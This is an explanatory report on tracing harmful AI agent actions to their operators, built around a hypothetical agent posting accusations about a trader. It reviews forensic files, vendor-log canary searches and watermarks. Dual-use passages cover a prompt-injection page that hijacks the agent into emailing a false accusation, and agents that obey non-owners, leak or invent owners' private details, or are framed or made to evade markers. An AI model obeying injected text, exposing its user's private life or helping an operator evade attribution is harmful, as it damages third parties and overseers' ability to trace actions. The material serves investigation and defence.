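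The direction of influence is also less certain than the paper's introduction claims. According to the introduction, the owners' tweets all came before their agents existed, which would rule out any effect of agents on owners. But according to the data collection section, the researchers took each owner's latest tweets as of 7 February, whether or not they predated the agent. Some owners may have been tweeting about their agents or repeating what the agents had written.

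### Posts that people may have typed

A more serious objection is that owners may have written some of the "agents'" posts themselves, in which case the posts would naturally resemble the owners' tweets. Luo and colleagues ran several tests to check for this.

They point out that the Moltbook posts were spread almost evenly around the clock, as they would expect from software. But the median agent posted only twice, so this pattern can only describe the agents as a group. Thousands of people typing in different time zones could produce the same pattern.

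They also removed accounts whose timing looked human. When they excluded 942 agents that met at least three of four suspicious criteria, such as long silences and few posts overnight, 36 of the 37 correlations remained significant. When they excluded the 2,142 agents with a CoV above 1.0, the cut-off that Li used for human influence, 32 remained significant. Even if the CoV were a sound test, it could not have checked most of the sample. Only 4,197 of the 10,659 agents had posted at least three times. The other 6,462 had at most one interval between posts, and so no variation to measure, so they stayed in the sample regardless of who had typed their posts.

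Finally, the researchers split the sample in half on each of 18 measures of automation, including posting volume and consistency of content. In each half, between 26 and 36 of the 43 correlations were significant. This makes it unlikely that a small, unusual group of accounts produced the whole effect, but it can't rule out typed posts scattered throughout the sample.

A post's wording is a better test than its timing of whether a person typed it, because detectors like those Desai's team studied could pick out human prose even from an account that posted only once. If the correlations held among the remaining posts, human typing could not explain them. An owner could still have told the agent what to say in those posts.

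### Why Moltbook authors seemed to have no style

Li concluded that Moltbook authors had no consistent topics or style of their own, which seems to contradict all this. For 3,139 authors with five or more posts, Li measured how much each author's posts differed in meaning, using the same technique as for the comments of the four coordinated accounts. On a scale where values near 1 mean the posts have very little in common, the average was 0.991 for authors Li classed as human-influenced and 0.982 for those classed as autonomous.

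The measure is poorly suited to detecting personal style, because it mainly reflects what a post is about. Someone who wrote about chess one day and tax the next, in the same style, would appear to have no signature. Li also contrasts Moltbook authors with people on ordinary social media, but gives no figure for those people and doesn't report how much posts by different Moltbook authors varied. If the figure for different authors were 0.999, an author whose own posts had a figure of 0.982 would have a detectable signature.

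Even if Li's result is correct, it is compatible with the correlations between agents and owners. Li compared single posts with one another, while Luo's team pooled each agent's posts and compared the averages across thousands of agent-owner pairs. Suppose that an agent's posts vary from 2 to 8 per cent capital letters, and that the average is 5.2 per cent for agents whose owners use many capitals and 5.0 per cent for other agents. Nobody could tell from a single post which group an agent belonged to, but a study of 10,000 pairs could detect the difference, because a correlation of just 0.02 is statistically significant in a sample that large.

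The detectors' success at naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Google suggests another reason accounts may be hard to tell apart. Agents have a consistent style, but much of it comes from their model. Two agents that run on Claude but have different owners may write more like each other than like their owners.

### Facts that an agent reveals about its owner

An agent's statements about its owner can be far more useful than its writing style. Luo and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Haiku to search all 44,588 posts for personal information about owners, ignoring anything already in the agent's bio. It flagged 6,220 posts with high confidence, and 3,685 agents (34.6 per cent) had at least one flagged post. Three quarters of the flagged posts revealed details of the owner's work, and about a quarter gave a location. Smaller shares concerned family and other relationships, money, daily routines and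 health.

Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. They judged 12 per cent of the confident flags to be wrong, and found missed disclosures in 1.7 per cent of the posts that Haiku had not flagged. They left out another 3,381 posts that Haiku had flagged with less confidence, even though most of those they checked were real disclosures. The count of 6,220 is therefore probably too low.

However, this does not mean that a reader could identify 34.6 per cent of owners. In one of the paper's examples of a disclosure about work, an agent says it helps its human with Android development, which narrows the possible owners to a few million people. Another agent gave its owner's time zone, said the owner had children, and named an app the owner had made. A search for the app's name might be enough to find that person.

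An investigator can identify someone by combining several ordinary facts. Suppose tallow_9 has mentioned over the months that its human lives in Mara's city, works in the bicycle trade and has twins. If the city has 300,000 adults, one in 3,000 works with bicycles, and one in 50 has twins, only about two people fit. No measure of style narrows the search nearly as much. The calculation assumes that the facts are independent and true.

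The personal details in agents' posts may not be true. The researchers checked whether a post revealed something about the owner, but could not check whether it was accurate. Language models invent plausible details, and Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to talk about how they had helped their humans, so an agent with little to report might have made something up. The researchers acknowledge this possibility in three striking cases, where agents described illnesses, lawsuits and money troubles that appeared nowhere in their owners' tweets. An investigator can often check at least the lawsuits in court records.

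Most of these disclosures were probably not deliberate. Nearly half of the flagged posts had a negative or mocking tone, which owners are unlikely to have requested. Agents that wrote more like their owners were slightly more likely to reveal something about them. The chance of a disclosure was 1.3 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the similarity score.

A culprit who expects an investigation can plant facts to frame someone else. Suppose the person running tallow_9 writes in its SOUL.md that its human is Otto, a dealer across town who has twins. The agent will then drop hints about Otto's shop and children in natural posts. Style can be forged too. Desai's team had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users given only a username and the name of a community. Among 166 users whom the model knew well and had already identified from real comments, it attributed at least one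 of its two imitations to the user it was imitating in 45 per cent of cases.

Mara should therefore ask who could have known each fact and when the agent first mentioned it. Anyone could have learned about Otto's shop from its website. If tallow_9 had mentioned a hospital appointment, and Otto confirmed it and had told only his family, few people could have planted that detail. A hint that appeared a year before anyone quarrelled with Mara is unlikely to be part of a plan to blame Otto for the accusation.

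## Records on the machine that runs the agent

If the police seize the server that runs tallow_9, they can read records that Mara and her forum never see. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Jan Gruber and Jan-Niclas Hilgert worked out which files OpenClaw leaves on such a machine and what an investigator could learn from each.

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire disk a researcher can copy at any time. They copied the disk, performed one known action, such as sending the agent a voice message or adding a calendar event, and copied the disk again. A program compared the two copies and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamp. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed.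 They had also read OpenClaw's source code to learn where to look.

They therefore knew which action produces which file. They did not test how often an investigator starting from the files would correctly tell a directed action from a self-initiated one, so nobody has measured the error rate of the tracing described below.

### What the agent leaves behind

In the version they studied, from February 2026, nearly everything was in a hidden folder called .openclaw in the operator's home directory.

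| Record | Location in .openclaw | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl | Messages, tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the vendor returned |
| Session index | agents/{id}/sessions/sessions.json | The chat service and sender linked to a session |
| Settings, with older copies | openclaw.json, openclaw.json.bak* | The model, permissions and chat services, now and earlier |
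| Persona and memory files | workspace/*.md, workspace/memory/ | Standing instructions and the agent's notes |
| Vendor credentials | agents/{id}/agent/auth-profiles.json | Keys to the account that pays for the model |
| Chat credentials | credentials/ | Chat logins, and which accounts may command the agent |
| Paired devices | devices/, identity/ | Phones and computers linked to the agent |
| Scheduled tasks | cron/jobs.json, cron/runs/ | What the agent was due to do, and when each task ran |
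| Subagents | subagents/runs.json | Work that the agent delegated to temporary helpers |

The credentials and paired devices mostly help identify the operator. A vendor key ties the machine to a paying account, and a paired phone ties it to whoever carries the phone. The transcripts, persona files and scheduled tasks are more useful for working out whether a person directed a particular action.

Gruber and Hilgert sort all these records into five "planes", which are reasoning, identity and configuration, knowledge, communication, and actions. A transcript belongs to several planes. The planes are a useful checklist for an investigator new to the software. Gruber and Hilgert also found that all the records listed in two earlier studies, of other AI software, fit into the five planes. That is weak evidence that the list is complete, because almost any record would fit categories this broad.

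### An email sent at 03:10

Suppose that at 03:10 one night, tallow_9 emailed Mara's main supplier to say that she sells stolen frames. An investigator with a copy of the disk should first search the transcripts for the supplier's address to find the tool call that sent the email. The call contains the recipient and the text, and its result shows whether the email went out. If there is no such call, somebody may have deleted it or used the email account without the agent.

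Each line of a transcript contains its own identifier and that of the line it follows, so the investigator can trace the email back to whatever triggered it.

The investigator might find a chat message from 03:08 that said "Email her supplier and say she sells stolen frames." OpenClaw labels the entry for such a message "user". If the message came through Telegram, the entry also includes the sender's name, handle, numeric ID and the time in UTC, which may differ from Mara's local time by hours. The investigator can compare the ID with the list of permitted senders in credentials/telegram-allowFrom.json. A match would be strong evidence that the email was a human-directed action, although it identifies only the Telegram account and not the person using it.

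The label "user" does not by itself show that a person wrote the message. When an agent delegates a task to a subagent, the subagent's transcript shows the task as a "user" message, even though the main agent wrote it. The investigator then has to search the main agent's transcript for the call that created the subagent, and keep working backwards from there.

If no message came before the email, the investigator can next check cron/runs/, which might show that a scheduled task started at 03:10. The task's definition in cron/jobs.json matters more than its start time. "Email Mara's supplier about the stolen frames" is an instruction that someone gave in advance, whereas "read my mail and deal with anything urgent" leaves the agent to decide whether to make the accusation. The investigator also needs to know who created the task, because an agent can schedule one itself. An earlier transcript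 may contain the call that created it and the request that prompted the call.

Finally, the trail might lead to a harmless request for a weekly digest of the forum, followed by a call that fetched a web page at 03:09. The result of that call contains the text the agent received, including an instruction for any AI agent reading it to email Mara's supplier with the accusation. The transcript preserves this instruction even if the page's publisher has since removed it.

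### When somebody else steers the agent

In that last case, a stranger has hijacked the agent through prompt injection. The operator owns the machine, pays for the model and holds every key, but the stranger chose the action. The attack works because the model receives the operator's request and the text of the page together, and may obey a command in either. Attackers can also hide commands in documents, emails, database entries and the output of other software, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do.

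The operator may not have noticed anything. With some models, including Google's Gemini, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer to the chat. An operator who was asleep at 03:10 could have woken to an ordinary digest that didn't mention the email.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that a simple log can show that an agent read a page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient or the wording came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. The order of events therefore doesn't prove a hijacking. Comparing texts helps identify the source. If the supplier's address appears on the page but not in the operator's messages, the agent's memory or the settings, it probably came from the page.

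However, a page can supply an address without containing any instructions. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection that checks whether the user's task would still justify a tool call if outside text could contribute only facts and details, not instructions. Writing a digest of a forum doesn't justify emailing a supplier, so the command on the page is the likely cause. But if the operator had asked the agent to warn the business partners of any trader accused of theft, an ordinary page accusing Mara could have led to the same email without any hidden command. The investigator therefore has to know what the operator asked for to interpret the page.

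Another defence, *AgentSentry* (2026), re-runs the agent from a saved state to find out whether its next action depends on the outside text. An investigator could try something similar after the event. Suppose the agent emails the supplier in 26 of 40 re-runs that include the page, and in none of 40 that leave it out. This would be good evidence that the page caused the email, if the re-runs closely matched the original conditions. AgentSentry saves the agent's state before the agent acts, but OpenClaw doesn't keep a complete copy of what it sent to the model, so the original conditions would be hard to reproduce.

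A hijacking can also begin long before the harmful action. The agent might have read the page on Monday, written "warn Mara's supplier" in its memory file, and acted on the note on Thursday. Thursday's transcript would contain no trace of the page, so the investigator would have to search earlier transcripts for the call that wrote the note. An attacker doesn't always need a page, either. Gruber and Hilgert cite laboratory experiments in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people who weren't their owners.

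An operator who wanted an alibi could publish the page and then have the agent read it. Investigators should find out who controls the page, when the hidden line appeared, and how the agent came to read it. It is more suspicious if the operator sent the agent the link at 03:05 than if the agent found the page through a search.

### The model's account of its reasons

Some transcripts contain blocks of "thinking", text the model generates about how it understood a request and why it chose a tool. Gruber and Hilgert call these the closest approximation to an agent's intent, but caution that OpenClaw can save only what the vendor sends back. Some models return their full reasoning, while the vendors of Claude and Gemini provide summaries. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive, but they also cite research in which models' explanations often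 left out the cues that had shaped their answers.

Suppose the block just before the email reads "The user wants me to warn the supplier." A model that had mistaken the page's command for the operator's would write the same thing. Only a request in the operator's messages or standing instructions would show that the operator wanted the email sent. Similarly, a block that doesn't mention the page is poor evidence that the page had no effect.

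These blocks are more useful as leads. If one refers to a note about Mara in the agent's memory, the investigator can check whether the note exists and find out how it got there.

### Gaps and deletions

By the time the operator hands over the machine or the police seize it, some of these files may be gone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes that investigators of AI systems collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. In the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert studied, the list of subagents could lose an entry within an hour. OpenClaw also kept logs outside its main folder, in /tmp/openclaw, and deleted those more than 24 hours old whenever it started. An investigator who restarts the agent to see how it behaves could therefore destroy the older logs.

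The operator can also tamper with the evidence. The transcripts and persona files are plain text, so anyone with access to the operator's account can edit them. Deleting a session through OpenClaw only renames the transcript and adds the time of deletion, so the transcript is easy to recover, but an operator can also delete the file directly. In the older, file-based versions, OpenClaw's cleanup command pruned transcripts but not the run logs of scheduled tasks, so an operator who relied on it might have removed a conversation but left a record of when a task ran.

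Gruber and Hilgert published a tool that compares the running logs with the transcripts. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody edited the transcript. The comparison works only while the logs survive, and a careful operator could edit both the logs and the transcript. OpenClaw also lets operators choose where the logs go and how much detail they include. Copies that the operator can't reach, such as the email in the supplier's inbox or the model vendor's own log, are harder to tamper with.

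Even without tampering, SOUL.md may have changed since the night of the email. If the agent read or edited the file with its own tools, the transcript will contain the text as it was at that point, but it won't show changes the operator made by hand. The older copies of openclaw.json include dates, so an investigator can usually work out roughly which settings applied at 03:10.

The same request can leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked their agent for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to HEARTBEAT.md. They attribute such differences to randomness in the model's output, small changes in the text that OpenClaw assembles for the model, and varying responses from outside services. But settings files and stored credentials came out the same each time. An investigator who finds no scheduled task should check HEARTBEAT.md before concluding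 that nobody gave the agent a standing instruction. And if the agent doesn't send the email when it is re-run, it could still have sent it in the original run.

### Other versions and other frameworks

Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, Debian Linux. They examined only the disk, not the computer's working memory or network traffic. OpenClaw doesn't save the full prompt to disk, but it might still be in memory if investigators arrive soon enough. Gruber and Hilgert also didn't test how long the records last.

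Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined the disk and memory records that three programs for running language models on the user's own computer leave on Windows and Linux. The records included prompt histories, which would be especially valuable if tallow_9 used a local model, since no vendor would have a copy of its prompts.

Many of the file locations in the table are already out of date. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, current versions keep transcripts in a database for each agent, and the old sessions folder holds only legacy and archived files. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* describes a similar move for scheduled tasks, whose run history is now kept for seven days. An investigator who arrives ten days after the email might find a task set for 03:10 but no record that it ran that night.

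OpenClaw has also added an audit record of which agents ran and which tools they used, described in OpenClaw's *Audit history*. It goes back at most 30 days and leaves out the content of messages and tool calls. An optional feature, off by default, records what OpenClaw knows about who started each run and links subagents to the agents that created them. This would help answer Mara's question about direction. Even when the feature is on, OpenClaw treats a paired device as evidence about the device, not as proof of which person used it. According to the documentation, "Absence of a row proves nothing", because a crash or a full queue can prevent OpenClaw from saving a record. By default, OpenClaw also deletes the temporary files from one-off command-line runs afterwards, including their audit records.

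Other frameworks can leave far less evidence. Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024), in *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, examined a framework in which several agents talk to one another. They gave it three tasks on a Windows 10 virtual machine, including writing a marketing email, and captured the disk, the memory and the network traffic. The disk showed when AutoGen was installed. The traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but encryption hid the content. Parts of the model's replies turned up in memory after only some of the tasks.

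They asked whether an investigator could tell a person's prompts from an agent's, but left the question for future work. In their set-up, a person wrote the first message, and then an agent called UserProxyAgent took over the user's side of the conversation. An investigator could recover the person's message from the script on the disk, but there was no lasting record of the later exchanges.

This was partly because AutoGen's developers had retired its logging function. Gruber and Hilgert add that Walker and colleagues did not treat the model's reasoning or a structured list of actions as evidence to look for. OpenClaw keeps transcripts because it needs them to supply the model with earlier conversations. An operator who wants to leave less evidence can choose a framework that doesn't keep transcripts.

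## Searching the model vendor's logs with planted markers

The records on an operator's machine help only after somebody has found the machine. If tallow_9 uses a hosted model, the vendor could name the account behind it, but would first have to find the right call among millions. Chocron and colleagues propose closing the observability gap described earlier by putting a recognisable marker where the agent will read it, then asking the vendor which account's model received it.

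They define agent attribution as identifying the operator, but their abstract sets a narrower goal, which their method achieves: linking the interaction to the account behind the model calls. Someone still has to find out who was using the account.

### Plant, request, search, return

Chocron and colleagues call the planted marker a canary. Mara can't run the search herself, because vendors would accept requests only from an authority they recognise, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. Suppose her forum's abuse team takes up the case. The search has four steps:

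1. The team plants a canary where tallow_9 will read it, for example by replying to one of its posts with a made-up case number.
2. The team notes when the agent fetched the reply, and asks each participating vendor to search a short period around that time.
3. Each vendor searches everything that customers sent to its models in that period.
4. A vendor that finds matching sessions ranks them and looks up their accounts. It can then warn or suspend an account holder itself, or pass the result to the team for further investigation or legal process.

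Planting a canary is easiest when the agent answers messages, because the authority knows from the time of the message which period of the logs to search. If the agent chooses where to go, the authority has to predict which pages or people it will turn to next, leave canaries there and set an alert for when the agent reads one. If the prediction is wrong, the canary appears in nobody's log, so the search fails but doesn't implicate an innocent customer. Tallow_9 is fairly predictable, since it fetches the forum's latest threads whenever its timer starts it.

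A match shows whose model read the case number, but it doesn't show who wrote the accusation, because tallow_9 had posted that before the search began. If a thief had used a stolen forum key to post the accusation by hand, the search would still lead to tallow_9's usual operator. But once the vendor has identified the account, it can search that account's earlier sessions for the accusation. The prompts in those sessions may also show whether a person asked for it.

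Instead of planting markers, a vendor could search its models' replies for the text of the accusation. That might work if tallow_9's framework posted the model's draft unchanged. Chocron and colleagues tested only markers placed in what the agent reads. Such markers also work for agents that do harm without publishing anything.

### Exact codes

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a made-up case number, that the vendor can find with an ordinary text search. In tests where the operator wasn't trying to hide, the search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random code planted in a server's response.

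Some codes may never reach the model, even if the operator is honest. Speech-recognition software can mistranscribe a code on a phone call, and an agent may summarise a web page before passing it to the model. When a language model first extracted the content of web pages, the eight most durable of 30 kinds of code each got through more than 60 per cent of the time. Codes got through more often in content that the agent needed, such as a filename, than in a page's hidden data.

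A long random code will almost never appear in another session by chance, but other agents may read it. If the abuse team's reply is public, any agent that summarises the thread that afternoon will pass the same case number to its own model. The forum could show the number only to tallow_9, but it might still spread. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed different details to each visiting scraper, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. Many chatbots seemed to repeat details that the sites had shown only to search engines, and some answered from stored copies. A code shown to one visitor can therefore reach the sessions of people who never opened the page, so a private message to tallow_9 would be safer.

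Seiden and colleagues' method needs no help from vendors, because the codes appear in the chatbots' public answers. However, it shows only which scrapers supply which chatbot, not which customer was using the chatbot.

### Markers made of meaning

A malicious operator can use software to reword everything the agent reads before it reaches the vendor, which may destroy an exact code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. These can survive rewording, and a classifier can search the vendor's logs for them.

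The authority plants a combination of these properties because one alone can't identify a session. Many callers are angry at any moment, for example. The authority secretly picks k properties at random from a list of n and works each one into what the agent will read. The vendor reports every session in which its classifier detects at least m of the k.

Suppose the list has 30 writing habits and the abuse team draws five for its messages to tallow_9: apologising first, mentioning a relative, asking two questions at once, quoting exact prices and changing the subject halfway. With m = 3, the vendor reports any session where it finds at least three of these habits. Setting m below five allows for habits that the agent's software removes or the classifier misses.

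Chocron and colleagues assume that the operator may know the whole list of properties and how many are drawn, but not which ones. With 30 properties, there are 142,506 possible draws of five. The properties should be about equally common in ordinary content, so that none stands out, and the agent's work should depend on them, so that removing them would impair that work.

### How well the search worked

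The researchers tested semantic canaries in three settings. In the first, a small language model wrote 200,000 conversations between a person and an agent, and the researchers added writing habits from a list of 30 to the person's messages. The second imitated an agent that collects web pages, using 10,000 real pages and 28 properties, such as reading like a local business or gambling site. In the third, an agent tried to break into 15 practice websites, which the researchers had marked with properties from the same 28.

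These are the results with five markers planted:

| | Conversations | Web pages | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers needed for a match (m) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| True-positive rate, no evasion | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| True-positive rate, operator rewords everything | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| True-positive rate, operator knows the list and targets it | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

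An operator who knows the list can defeat most searches of conversations but few searches of web pages. Chocron and colleagues explain that a web page repeats its purpose in its menus, headings and text, so some traces survive, whereas a short message shows each habit in fewer places.

The vendor can reduce false matches by requiring more markers for a match (a higher m), but it then misses more of the right sessions. For web pages, requiring all five markers cut the false-positive rate from 10.6 to 2.0 per cent and the true-positive rate from 96.9 to 86.3 per cent.

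The tests may overstate how well the method works. In the web and break-in tests, the marked samples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text in which to find the properties. The researchers didn't compare samples of equal length. In the break-in test without evasion, 27 of only 28 marked sessions matched, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82 per cent. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the break-in classifier's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed.

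The same small model wrote the conversations and inserted the markers. A classifier trained on this text may partly learn how that model expresses a habit and may do worse when a member of an abuse team writes the messages.

### What evasion costs the agent

Chocron and colleagues argue that an operator who removes the markers also damages the information the agent works with. When they planted nine markers in each conversation, targeted rewriting more than doubled the messages' length and lost 28 per cent of their names and 27 per cent of their numbers. The vendor still caught 84.7 per cent of the conversations. In the break-in tests, the same kind of rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 per cent with six markers, and from 31 to 9 per cent with seven.

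An operator could also refuse any content that might be marked. At the stricter settings the researchers used for this test, it would discard 84 per cent of ordinary conversations, 46 per cent of web pages and 43 per cent of unmarked break-in sessions.

They concede that they didn't measure these losses at the settings in the table, so we don't know what an operator would give up to bring the true-positive rate for conversations down to 19.2 per cent.

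How much this hinders an agent also depends on its task. An agent running a romance scam has to follow what its victim writes, and can't ignore five messages in six. A scraper that skips almost half of all pages may still collect enough to sell. Garbled threads would hardly hinder tallow_9, which could publish an accusation dictated by its operator even if it understood nothing on the forum.

### Twenty wrong candidates

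Even when nobody tries to evade it, a search of a busy vendor's logs can return many innocent customers. With nine markers and a threshold of six, Chocron and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 79 per cent for conversations and a false-positive rate of 0.20 per cent. The calculations that follow apply their rates to an example that is not theirs.

Suppose 10,000 sessions were active in the period that the vendor searches, and one of them was tallow_9's. The expected number of false candidates is

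9,999 × 0.002 ≈ 20

The search would return about twenty wrong sessions, with a 79 per cent chance of also returning the right one. The likelihood ratio of a match is 0.79 / 0.002 = 395, far higher than in the earlier example with 1,000 possible operators. But the odds for each session start at 1 to 9,999, so a match raises the probability that it is the right one to only about 4 per cent. With the five-marker settings in the table, searching the same number of sessions would produce about 150 false candidates for conversations, 360 for break-ins and 1,060 for web pages.

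The abuse team could draw a fresh set of markers the next day and keep only the candidates that match both times. If the two searches were independent, the figures would be

False candidates: 9,999 × 0.002² ≈ 0.04

Chance of catching the right one twice: 0.79² ≈ 62%

A candidate that matched twice would then have about a 94 per cent chance of being the right one. But there is a 38 per cent chance that at least one of the searches would miss the right candidate.

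#### Why the second search may add less

Independence is doubtful because some customers may be prone to false matches whatever the team draws. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sessions belong to chatty people whose messages show many of the listed habits, and each of these sessions has a 20 per cent chance of matching. If the others never match, the first search produces about 20 false candidates. If the same people are chatting the next day, about four will match both times, a hundred times as many as if the matches were independent. A candidate that matched twice would then be the right one only about 13 per cent of the time.

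The break-in results suggest that such clustering can be severe. On average, an unmarked session set off 6.3 of the 28 detectors (22.5 per cent). If the detectors fired independently, seven chosen at random would all fire in about three of every 100,000 unmarked sessions. The measured rate was 1.8 per cent, roughly 600 times as high, so false matches must be concentrated in certain sessions. Conversations may behave differently. Chocron and colleagues make no general claim about how often the properties occur together and did not test repeated searches.

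Large customers create another problem. Tallow_9 will probably be in a new session on the second day, so the vendor has to compare accounts rather than sessions. If a company has 500 sessions running during each search, the chance that at least one of them matches falsely is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Its account would appear in both lists about 40 per cent of the time, even if all its sessions were independent. The vendor should therefore consider how many sessions each candidate had running.

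Repeated searches may also give correlated results for the right account. If the operator's software preserves the markers in one search, it will probably preserve them in the next, which would raise the chance of two correct matches above 62 per cent, but no higher than 79. If the software removes the markers, repeating the search won't help much. In a separate test with nine markers, an operator who knew the list cut the true-positive rate to 47 per cent at a threshold of four, and the rate would probably be even lower at six.

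Exact codes avoid most of these calculations, since hardly any unrelated session will contain one. An abuse team that doesn't know whether the operator is hiding could try a private code first, and turn to semantic markers if no vendor finds it.

### Why watermarks don't usually name an account

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a vendor adds to its model's output. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two lists at each step, and the vendor nudges the model towards one of them. Someone with the key can check whether a text contains more words from the favoured list than expected by chance. If it does, the vendor's model probably wrote the text, but the watermark doesn't show which customer was using the model, because every customer's text carries the same kind of mark.

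Chocron and colleagues conclude that watermarks can at best identify the model, and argue that a signal for finding an account has to come from the authority and travel through the agent into the vendor's logs. This is true of ordinary watermarks, but a vendor could also put a customer number into the watermark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) shows mathematically how to do this. Its example is a chatbot that runs romance scams through the scammer's own account. The vendor has a different pair of keys for each binary digit of the customer number, and uses one key from each pair to record a 0 or a 1. Anyone holding the keys can read the number back from the scam messages, even after some editing.

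A watermark that identifies the customer needs more text than one that only shows a model was involved. A vendor with 180 million customers needs 28 binary digits to give each a different number, and each digit takes some text to encode. In *HiMark*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid 32 digits in texts of 300 tokens (words or parts of words). They recovered 97.3 per cent of the digits from unaltered text and 90.0 per cent after paraphrasing. These appear to be rates for single digits, because a weaker method they tested scored close to 50 per cent, as guessing would. If errors were independent, all 32 digits would be right only 42 per cent of the time in unaltered text and 3 per cent of the time after paraphrasing. Extra digits for correcting errors would help but would require still more text.

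Watermarks work especially poorly for coding agents, because a watermark needs a choice between several reasonable next words and code often allows only one. *DERMARK* (2025) reports that watermarks carrying a message often fail to embed in code for this reason. Putting a customer's number in the watermark also creates a privacy risk, because anyone able to read it could trace harmless writing back to that customer. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting the number and not relying on a watermark alone in serious cases.

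To identify a customer from the text alone, a vendor would have to start putting a customer number in its output before the harm occurred. If tallow_9's vendor had done so, Mara could have asked it to read the number from the accusation, without planting any markers. Without a customer number in the text, the vendor has to search its logs.

### What a fingerprint adds

A model fingerprint is a set of behavioural traits that an investigator can use to recognise a model, like those used by the classifiers of browsing sessions. Planted content can prompt an agent to reveal such traits. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services for agents that break into computer systems. An agent has to name its model and write some text, such as a note explaining a change, to obtain what look like valuable passwords. The decoys also measure traits of the agent's framework,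 such as how long it waits for a slow reply.

Their method identified the right model out of 15 in at least 90 per cent of attacks, and the right framework out of four in 92 per cent. When the researchers told agents to give a false model name, the stated names became useless, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the model.

Like the earlier classifiers, this method can't separate two customers who use the same model and framework. But a vendor identified by a fingerprint can also use it to choose which sessions to search. If a fifth of the 10,000 sessions used the model that the fingerprint points to, searching only those would cut the twenty false candidates to about four. If the fingerprint is right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the search, the chance of including tallow_9's session would fall from 79 to about 71 per cent.

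### When the vendor has no log to search

The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own hardware, because no vendor receives the marker. If the agent uses a downloadable model hosted by another company, the method can still work as long as that company keeps logs and cooperates.

Vendors keep prompts for a limited time, and for some customers they don't keep them at all. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect API abuse, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. That is long enough to search for a freshly planted marker. But if Mara complains six weeks after the accusation, the vendor may still be able to name the account but no longer have the session in which the model wrote it.

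OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how some business customers can have their prompts and replies discarded as soon as the model has answered. A vendor could search such a customer's requests for a marker only while processing them, so it would need to know the marker beforehand. But in the protocol, the vendor is asked to search only after the agent has read the marker. Not all vendors offer immediate deletion for every model, however. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' data retention from businesses that want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

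If an operator spreads an agent's work over several vendors, each vendor's logs may contain too few of the markers for a match. Even a correct match can lead to the wrong person. If the operator is using a stolen account, the log leads to the victim of the theft, and if the operator bought access through a reseller, it may lead only to the reseller.

The method also depends on vendors being willing to search their logs and doing so honestly. Chocron and colleagues assume both, and they didn't test the protocol inside a real vendor. They timed the search for exact codes on collections of up to 13,000 documents, and search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. That is encouraging, but it is far from a test on a large vendor's traffic. Honesty matters most when the vendor is also the operator, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face intrusion.

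### The privacy of other customers

Under the protocol, the vendor runs the search itself, and the authority doesn't see unrelated conversations. But the vendor's classifier has to examine every session in the period, and in the example above, staff might then read the conversations of twenty innocent customers to find one culprit. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept only authorised requests, keep records of them for audit, and review each match before acting on it.

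A vendor would also have to ask why the authority wants to know who read something. A government could plant a code in a banned article and ask which accounts had used an AI to summarise it. The search would work as well as it does for tallow_9, but it would identify people who had harmed nobody. Checking that a request comes from the police doesn't prevent this, so the vendor or a court needs to see evidence that the agent did something wrong before the search begins.

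## Accounts, signatures and custody of keys

Investigators have to search vendors' logs because nobody recorded beforehand who ran the agent. A website can ask who runs an agent when the agent registers, and the agent can sign every request to prove its identity. This structural evidence exists before anyone complains, but its value depends on who has had access to the signing keys.

### Claiming an agent on Moltbook

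*We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, by Spinner and Illingworth, describes how Moltbook links agents to owners through X. A program sends Moltbook a name and a description. Moltbook returns an API key, which works as the agent's password, along with a claim link and a verification code. Once the owner has opened the link and posted the code on X, the agent can start posting.

The claim shows that somebody with access to that X account used the code. This is a useful lead on the operator, because X may have the account's email address and login locations. But the account may be under a false name, or the operator may have paid a stranger to post the code.

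The claim also happens only once. Afterwards, Moltbook accepts any post that arrives with the right API key, whether it comes from an OpenClaw agent, a short script or a person typing a command. If Mara's forum used the same system, she could find out which X account claimed tallow_9, but not who sent the accusation.

The claim also does not limit how many agents one person runs. Spinner built a bot to summarise Moltbook's popular themes and was disappointed that other agents ignored it. Spinner began planning a group of sock puppets to engage with the bot, but decided against it.

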